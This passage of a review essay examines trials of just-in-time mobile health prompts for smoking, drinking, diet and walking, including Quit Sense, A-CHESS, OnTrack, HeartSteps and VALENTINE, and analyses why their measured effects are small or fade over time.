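Naughton, Hope and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, recruited 209 smokers in England, nearly all through Facebook advertisements. Everyone got a text message with a link to the National Health Service's quit-smoking website, and half also got an invitation to install the Quit Sense app. The main measure of success was smoking no more than five cigarettes in six months and none in the last week, confirmed by a posted saliva sample.

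| Six-month outcome | Quit Sense (104 people) | Web link only (105 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported abstinence | 25 (24.0%) | 16 (15.2%) |
| Returned a usable sample | 13 | 3 |
| Abstinence confirmed | 12 (11.5%) | 3 (2.9%) |

The confirmed rate was about four times as high in the Quit Sense group, 11.5% against 2.9%, and the odds ratio of 4.4 was significant. Most of that ratio comes from the middle row, because 52% of those reporting abstinence in the Quit Sense group posted a sample, against 19% in the other group. Of the 16 usable samples returned, 15 confirmed the person's report. Perhaps the people who didn't post a sample were smoking, in which case the confirmed figures are closer to the truth. They may also have seen little reason to post one for a £5 voucher, particularly if the trial had given them only a web link. On self-report alone, the odds ratio falls to 1.76, with an interval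 from 0.88 to 3.53.

The pattern over time doesn't fit the theory very well either. Location messages should help most in the first weeks after quitting, when the app sends most of them. But at six weeks, 19.2% of the Quit Sense group and 20.0% of the other group reported a smoke-free week. Fewer Quit Sense users reported smoking in the first two weeks of their attempt (70.4% against 80.8%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ in the strength of their urges, their confidence, or how often they used strategies to prevent a lapse, all of which the app is supposed to change. Naughton and colleagues suggest that Quit Sense helps people stay abstinent rather than quit in the first place. That is possible, but the app would have to do it after most people had stopped using it.

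The median user engaged with the app for ten days. Three quarters of those invited installed it, and about half of the installers with usage records were still using it on their quit date, when the location messages begin. The app can send messages to people who never open it, so these figures may understate exposure. However, recruitment ran from November 2020 to January 2021, when pandemic restrictions kept people at home. An app that distinguishes risky places from safe ones can do little for a user who spends the day in one place. The researchers also interviewed 15 Quit Sense users and five people from the other group at around six weeks, and that attention may have helped some of them.

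Naughton and colleagues ran this trial to test feasibility, and it succeeded at that. Automated recruitment cost about £19 a person, and 77% of participants reported their smoking at six months. The researchers conclude that a definitive trial is warranted, and the self-reported difference of nearly nine points is large enough to justify one. That trial would need to offer a bigger reward for returning a sample, and ideally its comparison group would have its own app.

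### Drinking and the warning near the bar

The best-known group trial of phone support for drinking tested A-CHESS, the Addiction–Comprehensive Health Enhancement Support System. One of its features closely resembles a just-in-time prompt. *Couple-Focused Smartphone Intervention to Reduce Problem Drinking*, a report on a pilot trial of a version for couples, describes how the phone can warn someone near a place marked in advance as risky, such as a bar where they used to drink. The other features, which have little to do with timing, include a discussion board, games and guided meditation for distress, information about treatment, and a weekly check-in.

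David Gustafson and colleagues tested an app on 349 people leaving residential treatment for alcohol problems. According to *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men Who Have Sex With Other Men*, 170 of them got the app for eight months in addition to the usual services, and the other 179 got only the usual services. Four months after losing access to the app, the first group reported significantly fewer risky drinking days than the second. They also had 1.94 times the odds of reporting abstinence in the previous month (95% CI 1.14 to 3.31). About 78% of each group was still in the trial at that point, which is good for people just out of treatment.

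It is encouraging that the effect lasted beyond the end of the program, but the bar warning had stopped by then, which makes it a less likely cause. The app group had also received a smartphone with phone service and a data plan, which may have made it easier for people rebuilding their lives after residential treatment to keep appointments and stay in touch with sober friends. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Addiction Comprehensive Health Enhancement Support System (A-CHESS)* summarizes a later analysis, which found that A-CHESS users were more likely to attend outpatient treatment. The app appeared to cut risky drinking days by 11% through this increase in attendance alone.

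A second trial compared A-CHESS with telephone counselling, which has no access to a person's location. In *Efficacy and Comparative Effectiveness of Telephone and Smartphone Remote Continuing Care* (McKay, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022), 262 people in intensive outpatient programs either continued with that treatment alone or added telephone counselling, A-CHESS, or both for a year. According to the protocol, *Effects of automated smartphone mobile recovery support and telephone continuing care*, a technician sat down with each A-CHESS user to enter their high-risk locations and relapse triggers, and to program what the panic button would do.

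Remote support improved drinking outcomes, according to Penn LDI's *Additional Remote Support Helps Patients Undergoing Intensive Outpatient Treatment*, but outcomes were similar whether people got counsellor calls, the A-CHESS app or both. The app gives location warnings, whereas a counsellor on the phone cannot know that a client has just walked up to a bar. If those warnings were the main reason the support worked, A-CHESS should have produced better outcomes than the calls, or at least improved outcomes when added to them. This is some evidence that regular contact with a source of help matters more than the timing of that help. It isn't strong evidence, because groups of about 65 could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, and a counsellor may help in other ways that make up for bad timing.

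The protocol *Using smartphones to decrease substance use via self-monitoring and recovery support* separates surveys from support. One group answers momentary surveys, and another receives only support tools taken from A-CHESS, with two hours of training in how to use them. The separation matters because a person who reports her cravings several times a day may start to notice and manage them without any advice. In Quit Sense, only the app group logged its cigarettes, so that trial cannot separate the effect of logging from the effect of the messages.

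### OnTrack and the diet that changed halfway

OnTrack, a weight-loss app, comes closer than any of these to a full JITAI, because it predicts lapses and offers advice only when one is likely. A lapse means breaking the diet, for example by eating an unplanned dessert. *Optimizing a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Improve Dietary Adherence* (Goldstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the app works. It sends six surveys a day, between 8:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., with up to 17 questions about mood, urges, surroundings and other triggers. A set of decision trees, trained on data from earlier participants and then adjusted to the individual, predicts whether the person will report a lapse at the next survey, about two and a half hours later. If so, the app shows a screen or two of advice.

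During development, OnTrack's model predicted 70% of lapses and correctly identified 72% of periods without one. People on such diets lapse three or four times a week, and OnTrack detects high risk about once a day, so about half of its warnings would be false alarms even if it predicted every lapse.

Forman, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized controlled trial of OnTrack, a just-in-time adaptive intervention*, gave 181 people with overweight or obesity a commercial online program from WW (formerly Weight Watchers) for ten weeks, either alone or with the OnTrack app. This is a fair test of what the app adds to a diet program people might follow anyway. Midway through the study, WW replaced its diet plan, Beyond the Scale, with a more flexible one called Freestyle, which in effect split the study into two trials, one for each plan.

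On the old plan, people with OnTrack lost 4.7% of their weight, compared with 2.6% for people without it. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points. OnTrack had no such advantage on the new plan, and this difference between the plans was highly significant (F = 9.68, p = .002).

Those figures suggest that under Freestyle, OnTrack users lost less weight than people without the app. The contrast being tested is the difference between the app's effects on the two plans, and F is the square of the ratio of that contrast to its standard error. The Beyond the Scale groups alone contribute a standard error of nearly one point, so the contrast must be at least three points. OnTrack's advantage on Beyond the Scale was only 2.1 points, so on Freestyle its users must have lost at least roughly a point less than people without the app. This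 calculation assumes that the published means and the test come from the same statistical model, and the shortfall could be due to chance. Even so, the estimate differs considerably from the simplest reading of the result, that the app helped on one diet and made no difference on the other.

Under Freestyle, OnTrack users were also less satisfied and less engaged, and the algorithm predicted their lapses less accurately. Lapses may be harder to identify on a looser diet, both for the person answering the survey and for a model trained on stricter plans. But the plan people followed depended on when they joined, so the participants on each plan may have differed in other ways. Forman and colleagues call their results "qualified support" for the app. If a change to a diet plan run by someone else can erase the app's benefit, a prompt that works in one program may not work in another.

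Two further studies cast doubt on how OnTrack is supposed to work. Goldstein, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *Examination of the relationship between lapses and weight loss*, followed 121 OnTrack users for ten weeks and found no significant association between how often people lapsed each week and how much weight they lost. If lapses don't predict weight loss, preventing them may not help people lose weight. The expected association did appear among people who completed fewer surveys and opened less of the advice. One possible reason is that the app records lapses only through surveys, so someone who answers all six will report more lapses than someone who eats the same food but skips some surveys.

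Goldstein, Thomas and colleagues, in *Refining an algorithm-powered just-in-time adaptive weight control intervention*, randomly assigned 121 people to versions of OnTrack with eight or 17 questions per survey. People answered the longer survey less often, but it gave the algorithm more complete data and made its predictions more accurate. Behavioural outcomes were still the same in both groups. The extra burden may have cancelled out the gain from better predictions, or the gain may have been too small to matter. This result supports the warning by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, against treating a model's predictive performance as proof of clinical benefit.

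### Why the pooled estimates look so much better

None of these trials found a large, reliable effect, but one widely quoted average is large. Xu and Smit (2023), in *Using a complexity science approach*, pooled 21 effect sizes from 592 participants and got a g of 0.77 (95% interval 0.32 to 1.22). g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.77 means that the average person after the program did better than about 78% of people before it. On the same scale, Smart-T's odds ratio of 1.81 is about 0.33.

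The main problem is that all the studies in this meta-analysis used a pre-post design, so any change in the meantime is counted as an effect of the program. OnTrack shows how misleading this can be. Forman, Goldstein, Zhang and colleagues reported in *OnTrack* that, in an early test without a control group, app users on an online diet plan lost 3.13% of their weight in eight weeks. In the later randomized trial, people on the old WW plan who never had the app lost 2.6% in ten weeks. The plans and durations differed, but most of that 3.13% could well have come from the diet.

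People also tend to join a health program when things are going badly, and they often improve somewhat without help. As an invented example, suppose adults average 6,000 steps a day with a standard deviation of 1,500, and a study recruits people in a week when they are averaging 4,500. If one week's steps correlate at 0.7 with another's, the expected average for these people in a later week is

6,000 − 0.7 × 1,500 = 4,950.

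Participants gain 450 steps, or 0.3 standard deviations, through regression to the mean, even without a program. The novelty of wearing a tracker and the seasonal effect of starting in January and finishing in spring can add to this gain, so an app that has no effect could still show a respectable improvement.

The choice of standard deviation can also enlarge a pre-post figure. Some analyses divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is smaller than the standard deviation between people when the two measurements of each person are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 0.3 becomes nearly 0.5. A reader comparing g across reviews has to check which standard deviation each one used.

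Small studies overstate effects on average when their results are published selectively. Researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to accept, a significant result than a null one, and in a small study only a large estimate can be significant. With 20 people in each of two groups, the difference has to exceed about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in a study of that size will be more than three times too big. The 21 effect sizes were based on an average of about 28 participants each. Xu and Smit report that their summary effect was robust to bias, but a statistical check on the published estimates cannot make up for the studies' lack of control groups. They call for high-quality randomized trials and for data on people who don't stick with the program.

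More recent reviews are less favorable. A 2025 meta-analysis of 13 studies of sitting and physical activity, with 756 participants, found less sedentary time (a standardized difference of 0.42) and more light activity (0.32). The effect on moderate or vigorous exercise was not significant, and neither was the long-term effect. Reducing sitting is perhaps the easiest thing a prompt can achieve, and it doesn't mean people will exercise more in the long term.

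Results for diet are similar. *Application of Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in Dietary Health Management*, a 2026 review by Li, Jiao and colleagues, found 20 studies, 11 of them randomized trials, with 2,948 participants in total. Near-term results such as fruit, vegetable and salt intake improved fairly consistently. Most studies showed no clear advantage over the comparison group for weight, blood pressure and other clinical results. The review lists the largest study, a randomized trial of a program called myBPmyLife with 602 participants, among those that improved engagement or self-monitoring without a matching clinical gain.

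Li and colleagues argue that clinical measures take longer to respond, so judging these programs by weight and blood pressure undervalues them. That is a fair point about a ten-week study of blood sugar. But the same results would appear if the programs changed small behaviours too little to matter, and only longer trials can separate the two explanations. Some of the "consistent" benefits are also weak evidence, because answering notifications and logging meals are measures of engagement, not of eating.

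The review's definition of a JITAI is also broad enough to include a program that sent messages at fixed times and another that replied only when the user texted it first. An average over programs like these gives a designer little evidence about whether good timing helps.

In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a review published in August 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues searched for studies covering ten chronic physical illnesses, from diabetes to stroke, and found only 14 by mid-2025. Six gave preliminary evidence of more activity and three of less sitting. The researchers map the evidence without pooling it and call for large randomized trials. Such trials are still needed eleven years after the first papers on micro-randomized trials, which suggests that these programs are easier to build than to test.

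### How a group trial could test timing

Smart-T probably helps low-income smokers quit, and the evidence that A-CHESS helps people leaving treatment for alcohol problems is somewhat firmer. The comparison groups in these trials got a little-used app, a web link or ordinary care. We can't tell from the trials whether the timing of the advice contributed, because the programs also differed from their comparisons in the content and amount of advice and in the attention people received.

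To isolate the effect of timing, a trial would need to give both groups the same app and the same number of the same messages. One group would get each message when the program estimated that the risk was high, and the other would get it at a random time of day. Any difference in quitting would then come from the timing. A group trial like this would also detect effects that a micro-randomized trial can miss, such as people deleting the app in week three because it kept interrupting them at bad moments.

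However, the contrast would be weaker than it sounds. In Smart-T, 38% of messages were for high-risk moments, so a random schedule using the same rule would reach a "risky" moment by chance more than a third of the time. The trial would also need to be very large. If timing accounts for half of Smart-T's benefit, 16.4% of people would quit with the well-timed version and 13.2% with the randomly timed one. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,900 people in each group, making it more than eight times the size of Hébert and colleagues' trial, which took four years to collect its data.

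They propose a factorial trial next, in which researchers randomly switch each component on or off for each person, so one set of participants can test several components at once. It would show whether the counsellor button or the nicotine suggestions produced the effect. Trials of learning algorithms such as PEARL and DIAMANTE come closer to testing timing, because they include people whose messages are chosen at random. For a small team with a few dozen volunteers, randomizing each prompt is more realistic.

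## Exercise prompts randomized several times a day, and why their effect fades

Walking suits micro-randomized trials well because a wristband can count steps every minute. Researchers can see what people did after each prompt without sending a survey, which a busy or upset person might skip. The best-known of these trials tested HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity to people who sit a lot. Its suggestions had a large effect at first, but the effect seems to have disappeared within about a month. A later trial with heart patients, VALENTINE, found a similar decline and no clear benefit to their walking ability after six months.

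### What these trials estimate

A program can't both send a prompt and stay silent at the same moment, so researchers can only estimate an average difference. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, define it as

β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

Y is the near-term outcome, such as steps in the half hour after decision point t. Āₜ₋₁ is the person's history of earlier prompts and silences. The 1 after it means that the program prompts now, and 0 means that it stays silent. The formula compares the same half hour with and without a prompt, given the same past. Iₜ = 1 restricts the comparison to moments when the person is available, which rules out times when they are driving, for example. Sₜ is anything the researchers want to split the results by, such as location or day of the study. If they leave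 it out, they get an average over all situations.

Qian and colleagues call this quantity the "causal excursion effect" because it measures a brief departure from the program's usual schedule. The effect depends on that schedule. A suggestion might work well if the program sends one every other day but do nothing if it sends four a day, because people have stopped paying attention. An estimate from HeartSteps applies to a program that sends about three suggestions a day, and a less frequent version might do better.

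With a constant chance of a prompt, researchers could simply subtract the average step count after silence from the average after a prompt. But step counts vary so much that this estimate would be very noisy. The usual method is centred, weighted least squares, which *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016) sets out. It predicts the outcome from what the program knew before it randomized, such as steps in the previous half hour, and estimates the prompt's effect at the same time. It chooses the values that minimize the sum, over all available moments, of

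[ steps − predicted steps − (A − p) × effect ]²

A is 1 for a prompt and 0 for silence, and p is the probability of a prompt. "Centring" means subtracting p from A. In HeartSteps p was 0.6, so a prompt counts as +0.4 and silence as −0.6. Suppose the prediction is 50 steps too low whenever the sun is out. The method multiplies that error by +0.4 in the 60% of sunny half hours with a prompt and by −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to zero. A poor prediction therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. This matters because nobody can write a correct model of how much a person will walk in the next half hour.

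When p never changes, as in HeartSteps, leaving out the centring gives the same estimate. The centring and the weights matter when a program prompts more often in some situations than in others. If it prompts with probability 0.8 when people are stressed and 0.2 when they are calm, most of the prompted moments are stressful and most of the silent ones are calm, so a raw comparison would mix up the effect of the prompt with the effect of stress. The method can correct this by giving each prompted moment a weight of 0.5 divided by the probability of a prompt at that moment. A prompted calm moment then counts 2.5 times and a prompted stressed moment 0.625 times. Silent moments get corresponding weights, so both groups contain the same mixture of stress and calm.

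### Five suggestions a day, at most

The HeartSteps team originally planned a decision point every minute of the waking day. Earlier data on people with jobs showed that their step counts varied most around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner, which suggested more room to add steps at those times. The team settled on five decision points a day, and each participant picked the exact times.

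At each decision point, the app sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, an "anti-sedentary" suggestion with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. The walks took two to five minutes. The anti-sedentary suggestions were for a minute or two of movement, such as stretching the arms. The app matched its wording to the person's location, the weather, the time and the day of the week. It sent nothing if the sensors indicated that the person was driving or already walking, and participants could switch suggestions off for up to eight hours at a time.

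The team had wanted to send two suggestions a day. In pilot testing, people missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average to three, expecting people to see two. The trial therefore measures the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not anyone saw it. A suggestion that someone reads probably has a larger effect.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the main results of a six-week study of 44 adults. Sending a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by 14% on average, or 35 steps on top of 253, which was just short of significance (p = .06). At the start of the study, the increase was 66%, or 167 steps. Walking suggestions increased steps by 24% on average (p = .02) and by 107% at the start. Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect, but step counts are a poor measure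 of standing up and stretching.

The percentages come from an analysis of the logarithm of the step count, which the researchers used because many half hours contain almost no steps and a few contain thousands. They added 0.5 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On that scale, going from 0 to 20 steps counts more than five times as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Much of the 14% could therefore come from people who got up briefly instead of not moving at all. The figure of 35 steps is 14% of 253, so the true number of added steps could be different.

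If each suggestion adds about 35 steps, three a day add about 105, or roughly one minute of walking. At the initial rate of 167 steps per suggestion, they would add about 500, or five minutes. An inactive person might benefit from five more minutes of walking a day, but only if the increase lasted.

Later analyses looked at when suggestions worked best. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, examined step counts minute by minute. People began to respond about ten minutes after a suggestion, and the response tapered off at around 40 minutes. The original 30-minute window was meant to give people time to act without counting much unrelated walking, but it seems to have missed the end of the response. People also responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sedentary.

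Qian and colleagues found that walking suggestions worked better at home or at work (an increase of about 53%, based on their estimates) than elsewhere (about 5%). This difference would give designers a simple rule, but it only just reached significance (p = .049) in one of several exploratory comparisons, so another trial needs to confirm it.

### When the line crosses zero

To study the decline, Qian and colleagues used data from 37 participants and modelled the effect as a straight line over the 42 days. On the log scale, counting the first day as day 0, they got

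effect = 0.507 − 0.018 × day

On day 0 this is 0.507, which gives the 66% increase (e^0.507 = 1.66). By day 20 it is 0.147, a 16% increase. The decline was statistically significant (p = .005).

This line reaches zero after about 28 days (0.507 ÷ 0.018), although this calculation is an illustration and not one of the trial's results. The two headline percentages give almost the same answer. An average increase of 14% is 0.131 on the log scale, and a straight line takes its average value at the midpoint, day 20.5. The line therefore falls from 0.507 to 0.131 in 20.5 days, and at that rate it reaches zero between days 27 and 28.

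After that the line is negative, reaching −0.231 by the last day, which would mean that a suggestion reduces steps in the next half hour by 21%. Suggestions could backfire like this, for instance if people became irritated and put off a walk they had been about to take. But a falling straight line will always go below zero if the study runs long enough. If the true effect dropped quickly in the first two weeks and then stayed at zero, the best-fitting line would still start high and end below zero, because it can't bend.

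The last day's estimate is also very uncertain. The line should be about as imprecise on the last day as on the first, because both are equally far from the middle of the study. On that assumption, a rough 95% interval for the last day runs from a 42% reduction to an 8% increase. Qian and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve, which stayed close to the line, so the line is a fair summary of the decline. But 37 people over six weeks are too few to distinguish an effect that fades to nothing from one that becomes mildly harmful. Researchers need a longer trial, with separate estimates for the later months, to tell the two apart.

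### VALENTINE's texts over six months

VALENTINE (Virtual Application-supported Environment to Increase Exercise) combined two trials in patients undergoing cardiac rehabilitation, which is supervised exercise for people recovering from heart disease or heart surgery. The researchers first randomized 223 patients to the full program or a comparison group, and included 220 of them in the analysis. They then repeatedly randomized texts within the program group.

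Everyone got a smartwatch, an Apple Watch for iPhone owners and a Fitbit for Android users. The program group also got text messages and an app for tracking activity and setting goals. At each of four daily times chosen by the patient, the system had a 25% chance of sending a text encouraging light activity, such as a short walk or standing up to stretch. It chose from 284 texts to suit the time of day, the weather, the day of the week and the stage of rehabilitation. Patients got slightly less than one of these texts a day, and a message about planning exercise roughly every two days.

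In *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, Golbus, Shi and colleagues analysed 70,552 randomizations in 108 patients. The near-term outcome was the patient's step count in the 60 minutes after each randomization.

| Days in the study | Effect of a text, Apple Watch (95% CI) | Effect of a text, Fitbit (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | +10% (−1 to 20) | +17% (7 to 28) |
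| 31 to 120 | +1% (−4 to 5) | No effect |
| 121 to 182 | +6% (0 to 11) | No effect |

The 66% increase in HeartSteps is for the first day only, so it isn't directly comparable to the first-month increases in VALENTINE. The HeartSteps line averages about 28% over its first 30 days. VALENTINE also counted steps over an hour instead of half an hour. If people took as many ordinary steps in the second half hour as in the first, and the prompt added none in the second, a 28% increase over 30 minutes would be 14% over 60. The two trials' results may therefore be quite similar, even though the patients in VALENTINE were already walking about 7,000 steps a day.

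In the Apple Watch group, the estimate for days 31 to 120 is close to zero and fairly precise. It rules out a reduction of more than about 4%, so the texts seem to have stopped working without doing harm in the following hour. The HeartSteps line therefore seems more likely to end below zero because the model assumed a straight line than because the prompts backfired, although the two programs differed in other ways.

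The 6% increase in the last two months is harder to explain. Suggestions to walk might have been more useful to patients who had finished their supervised sessions. Patients may also have noticed new messages, since the texts depended on the stage of rehabilitation. But the stage also changed after day 30, when the effect disappeared. Chance is a reasonable explanation too, because the lower limit of the interval is zero and the Fitbit group had no similar increase.

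### The patient's name made no difference

In *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, Atluri, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of the texts or the patients that changed the response. About half the texts included the patient's preferred name. Over the whole study, these worked no better than the others, with a ratio of 0.99 for both Apple Watch and Fitbit users. In the first month, when texts had the most effect, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.89, so if anything the name reduced the response, but neither result was significant. Neither time of day nor weekends made a consistent difference. Texts that suggested walking did slightly better than anti-sedentary texts among Apple Watch users (a ratio of 1.08, p = .05) but no better among Fitbit users.

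Some patients appeared to respond more. In the first month, texts had a 27% larger effect on Apple Watch users under 65 than on older ones, and on men than on women, but Fitbit users showed no such differences in that month. The analysis made 64 comparisons across the two devices and two periods, and five were significant. About three would be significant by chance even if none of the factors tested made a difference. All five concerned the patient's age, sex or heart condition rather than the text.

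The trial compared tailored texts with no texts, not with generic ones, so it can't show whether the tailoring helped. Each subgroup also had few patients. Still, a name and a sensible time of day are the easiest kinds of personalization to build, and the trial gave no sign that they keep the effect from fading. Atluri and colleagues suggest that patients may want texts that reflect their own goals, recent activity or work schedule.

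### No clear benefit at six months

*A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared how far patients in the two groups could walk in six minutes, using a test they took remotely. It found no significant difference at six months (p = 0.28).

| Program group's change minus comparison group's (95% CI) | Apple Watch | Fitbit |
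|---|---|---|
| Six-minute walk at 3 months, metres | −8.5 (−45.0 to 28.0) | +65.7 (16.2 to 115.3) |
| Six-minute walk at 6 months, metres | +31.1 (−8.0 to 70.2) | −7.4 (−62.9 to 48.2) |
| Steps per day at 6 months | +69 (−879 to 1,017) | −958 (−2,207 to 290) |

The Fitbit group's gain at three months was large enough to matter to a patient, but it had disappeared by six months, and Apple Watch users had no comparable gain at three months. The texts probably didn't cause it, since they stopped affecting Fitbit users' steps after day 30. Other parts of the program could have helped, or the result could be due to chance.

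The trial was less able to detect a benefit than its designers had intended. Only 169 of the 220 patients completed the walk test at both the start and the end. The comparison group also had smartwatches, which can encourage people to walk more, and was more active than the researchers had expected. The trial therefore tested what the app and texts add to a watch and a rehabilitation program, and its result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit for Apple Watch users.

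The texts increased steps in the next hour without any visible benefit later, and the simplest explanation is that the increase was tiny. At 7,000 steps a day and 16 waking hours, a patient takes about 440 steps an hour, so an increase of 10% to 17% is 44 to 75 steps. Patients got slightly less than one text a day, so the texts added perhaps 40 to 70 steps to the daily total, or at most 1%, and did so mainly in the first month. That is too few to change anyone's fitness measurably. The interval for daily steps among Apple Watch users extends more than 900 steps in each direction, so the group trial couldn't have detected a difference of 70 even if it had lasted.

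People may also compensate for a prompted walk by walking less later in the day. Qian and colleagues list this among the reasons a near-term gain may not lead to a long-term one. A trial that counts steps for only 30 or 60 minutes after a prompt would miss it. Counting the whole day's steps would catch it, but daily totals vary so much that the trial would need many more days of data.

### Building a habit and running for a year

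A prompt that stops having an effect may still have succeeded, if people have learned to walk without it. The Swiss app HabitWalk was designed with that aim. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) asked inactive adults to choose something they did once a day, such as finishing lunch, and to follow it with a brisk 15-minute walk. For the next 105 days, the app randomized two kinds of help each day, each with a 50% chance: a reminder shortly before the chosen moment, and a morning task in which people wrote a sentence committing themselves to the walk and rated how important it was to them. Every evening they rated how automatic the walk had become, using statements such as "I do without thinking".

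Reminders and commitment tasks appeared to strengthen the walking habit when people got both on the same day, but the researchers call this finding tentative. Taking the walk strengthened the habit, as expected, but a stronger habit did not make people more likely to take the walk. That result fits poorly with the idea that habits eventually replace prompts. Habits also developed so differently from person to person that no single curve described them.

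The analysis covered 24 people instead of the planned 34, so it could easily have missed modest effects. Daily randomization is also poorly suited to studying habits, which build up over weeks. Everyone got roughly the same number of reminders overall, and one more or one fewer on a given day can hardly change a habit. The evening questions also mentioned the person's chosen moment, which may have reminded everyone of the plan, including those who got no reminder that day. A trial that gave some people reminders for three months and others none would be a better test.

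*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for HeartSteps II, which extends the original design to a full year. The participants are inactive, overweight adults who wear a Fitbit and use the app. The trial keeps the five daily decision points for walking suggestions, but a learning algorithm sets the probability of sending one. The Fitbit also checks every five minutes how much the wearer has moved, and the app may send an anti-sedentary suggestion only if they have taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. Each week the app sets a goal 20 minutes above the previous week's activity, up to 150 minutes. According to the registry record on Syfrah, the primary outcomes include steps over the whole day as well as over the next 30 minutes, so the trial could detect whether people compensate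 for a prompted walk by walking less later. However, everyone gets the app, so the trial can't measure its overall effect.

*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues, 2025) used the HeartSteps II data to model each of ten participants separately. Each additional message in a day went with 13 to 26 more page views in the app. Some of these views are probably automatic, because the app shows its home screen whenever someone finishes with a notification. For four of the five Hispanic or Latino participants, each additional page view went with at least 6.7 more steps for every minute they wore the Fitbit. Taken literally, that is about 4,000 extra steps per page view in a ten-hour day, which can't be the effect of looking at a screen. People who are out walking have a reason to open the app and check their progress,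 so walking may account for some of the page views.

The study doesn't estimate the effect of a randomized prompt, and it is a poor guide to how that effect fades because it included only people with less than 40% of their data missing. People who lost interest and stopped responding were the least likely to qualify, and they are presumably the ones for whom the effect had faded most.

### Four explanations for the decline

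*Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomized trial with 93 students, found a decline similar to the one in HeartSteps and VALENTINE. The texts may have increased steps, but less so over time. None of these trials can establish why. At least four explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies.

Designers worry most about repetition, which leads to habituation. If this is why the effect fades, a prompt should work less well after several others in quick succession and better after a break. Micro-randomized trials already contain the data to check this, because randomization gives some people several prompts in a row and others none for a day or two. Researchers can compare how well the next prompt works after each. Gotzian (2023), a master's thesis that used HeartSteps data, modeled people as habituating to notifications and recovering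 between them. The recovery period made an important difference in its simulations.

Comparing HeartSteps with VALENTINE gives a little evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation. By day 28, when the HeartSteps line reaches zero, the app had sent each person up to about 84 suggestions. VALENTINE patients had received only about 28 activity texts and 14 planning messages by day 30, yet the effect was almost absent over the next three months. If only the number of prompts mattered, the effect should have lasted much longer in VALENTINE. But the trials had different participants and messages. VALENTINE's researchers also chose the periods for their estimates in advance, so we can't tell from them exactly when the effect ended.

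Lost novelty is a different problem, although it can look the same in the data. The messages may come to seem alike, or people may lose their initial enthusiasm for the whole program, including the new watch and app. In Healio's *Personalized texts a promising tool to improve step count among patients* (2024), Jessica Golbus, who led VALENTINE, argues for changing texts over time so that they "remain salient to patients". A trial could test this by randomly giving some people newly written messages after three weeks while keeping the number of messages the same. Drink Less, an app for people cutting down on alcohol, compared a standard reminder with a varied set of messages. If the novelty of the watch and app wears off, new wording won't help much. A trial could check this by giving people the equipment a month before the prompts begin. If the prompts still had their full effect then, that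 would rule out the equipment as the explanation.

The effect could also shrink because people are less available. They might leave the phone in another room, silence it, or already be walking at the prompt times they chose months earlier. In VALENTINE, it is unlikely that patients had stopped wearing their watches, since they wore them on a median of 181 out of 182 days and wearing time did not decline. But the researchers didn't record whether anyone read the texts. A log of when each message was opened would help distinguish people who missed it from people who read it and stayed seated.

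Finally, the easy gains may run out. Someone who gets a suggestion after lunch may discover a pleasant walk around the block. A month later, she either takes that walk every day without a suggestion or has decided that she doesn't like it. The suggestion no longer changes anything in either case, but in the first case the program has succeeded. A suggestion's effect is the difference between the steps people take with it and without it, so an effect of zero is consistent with both outcomes. The early HeartSteps figures imply 253 steps without a suggestion and 420 with one. If both numbers were later 253, people would have stopped responding, but if both were 420, they would have learned to walk without being asked.

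Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring how much people walk when no suggestion is sent. Gotzian notes that HeartSteps participants' overall steps stayed constant while the effect of suggestions faded. In the example, the overall average would fall if people had stopped responding and rise if they had learned, so a constant average suggests a mixture of the two, or some other change that hides the trend. The weather and the novelty of wearing a tracker also affect how much people walk, so researchers need a comparison group that wears the tracker but gets no suggestions. VALENTINE had such a group, and after six months the program group was not walking significantly more. That counts against the explanation that people had learned, though the trial could have missed a lasting gain of several hundred steps a day.

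What designers should do next depends on why the effect fades. After the first trial, the HeartSteps team tested an algorithm that sends fewer suggestions to anyone whose response is weakening, conjecturing that this would stop the decline. That should work if repetition is the cause. If the novelty has worn off or the easy gains have run out, sending fewer suggestions will interrupt people less but won't make the remaining suggestions more effective. The current version of the app, in a three-month pilot with 60 heart patients, also includes components meant to improve how people feel about physical activity, according to DecenTrialz. These might give people a reason to walk when no suggestion arrives.

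## Smoking, drinking and eating prompts randomized moment by moment

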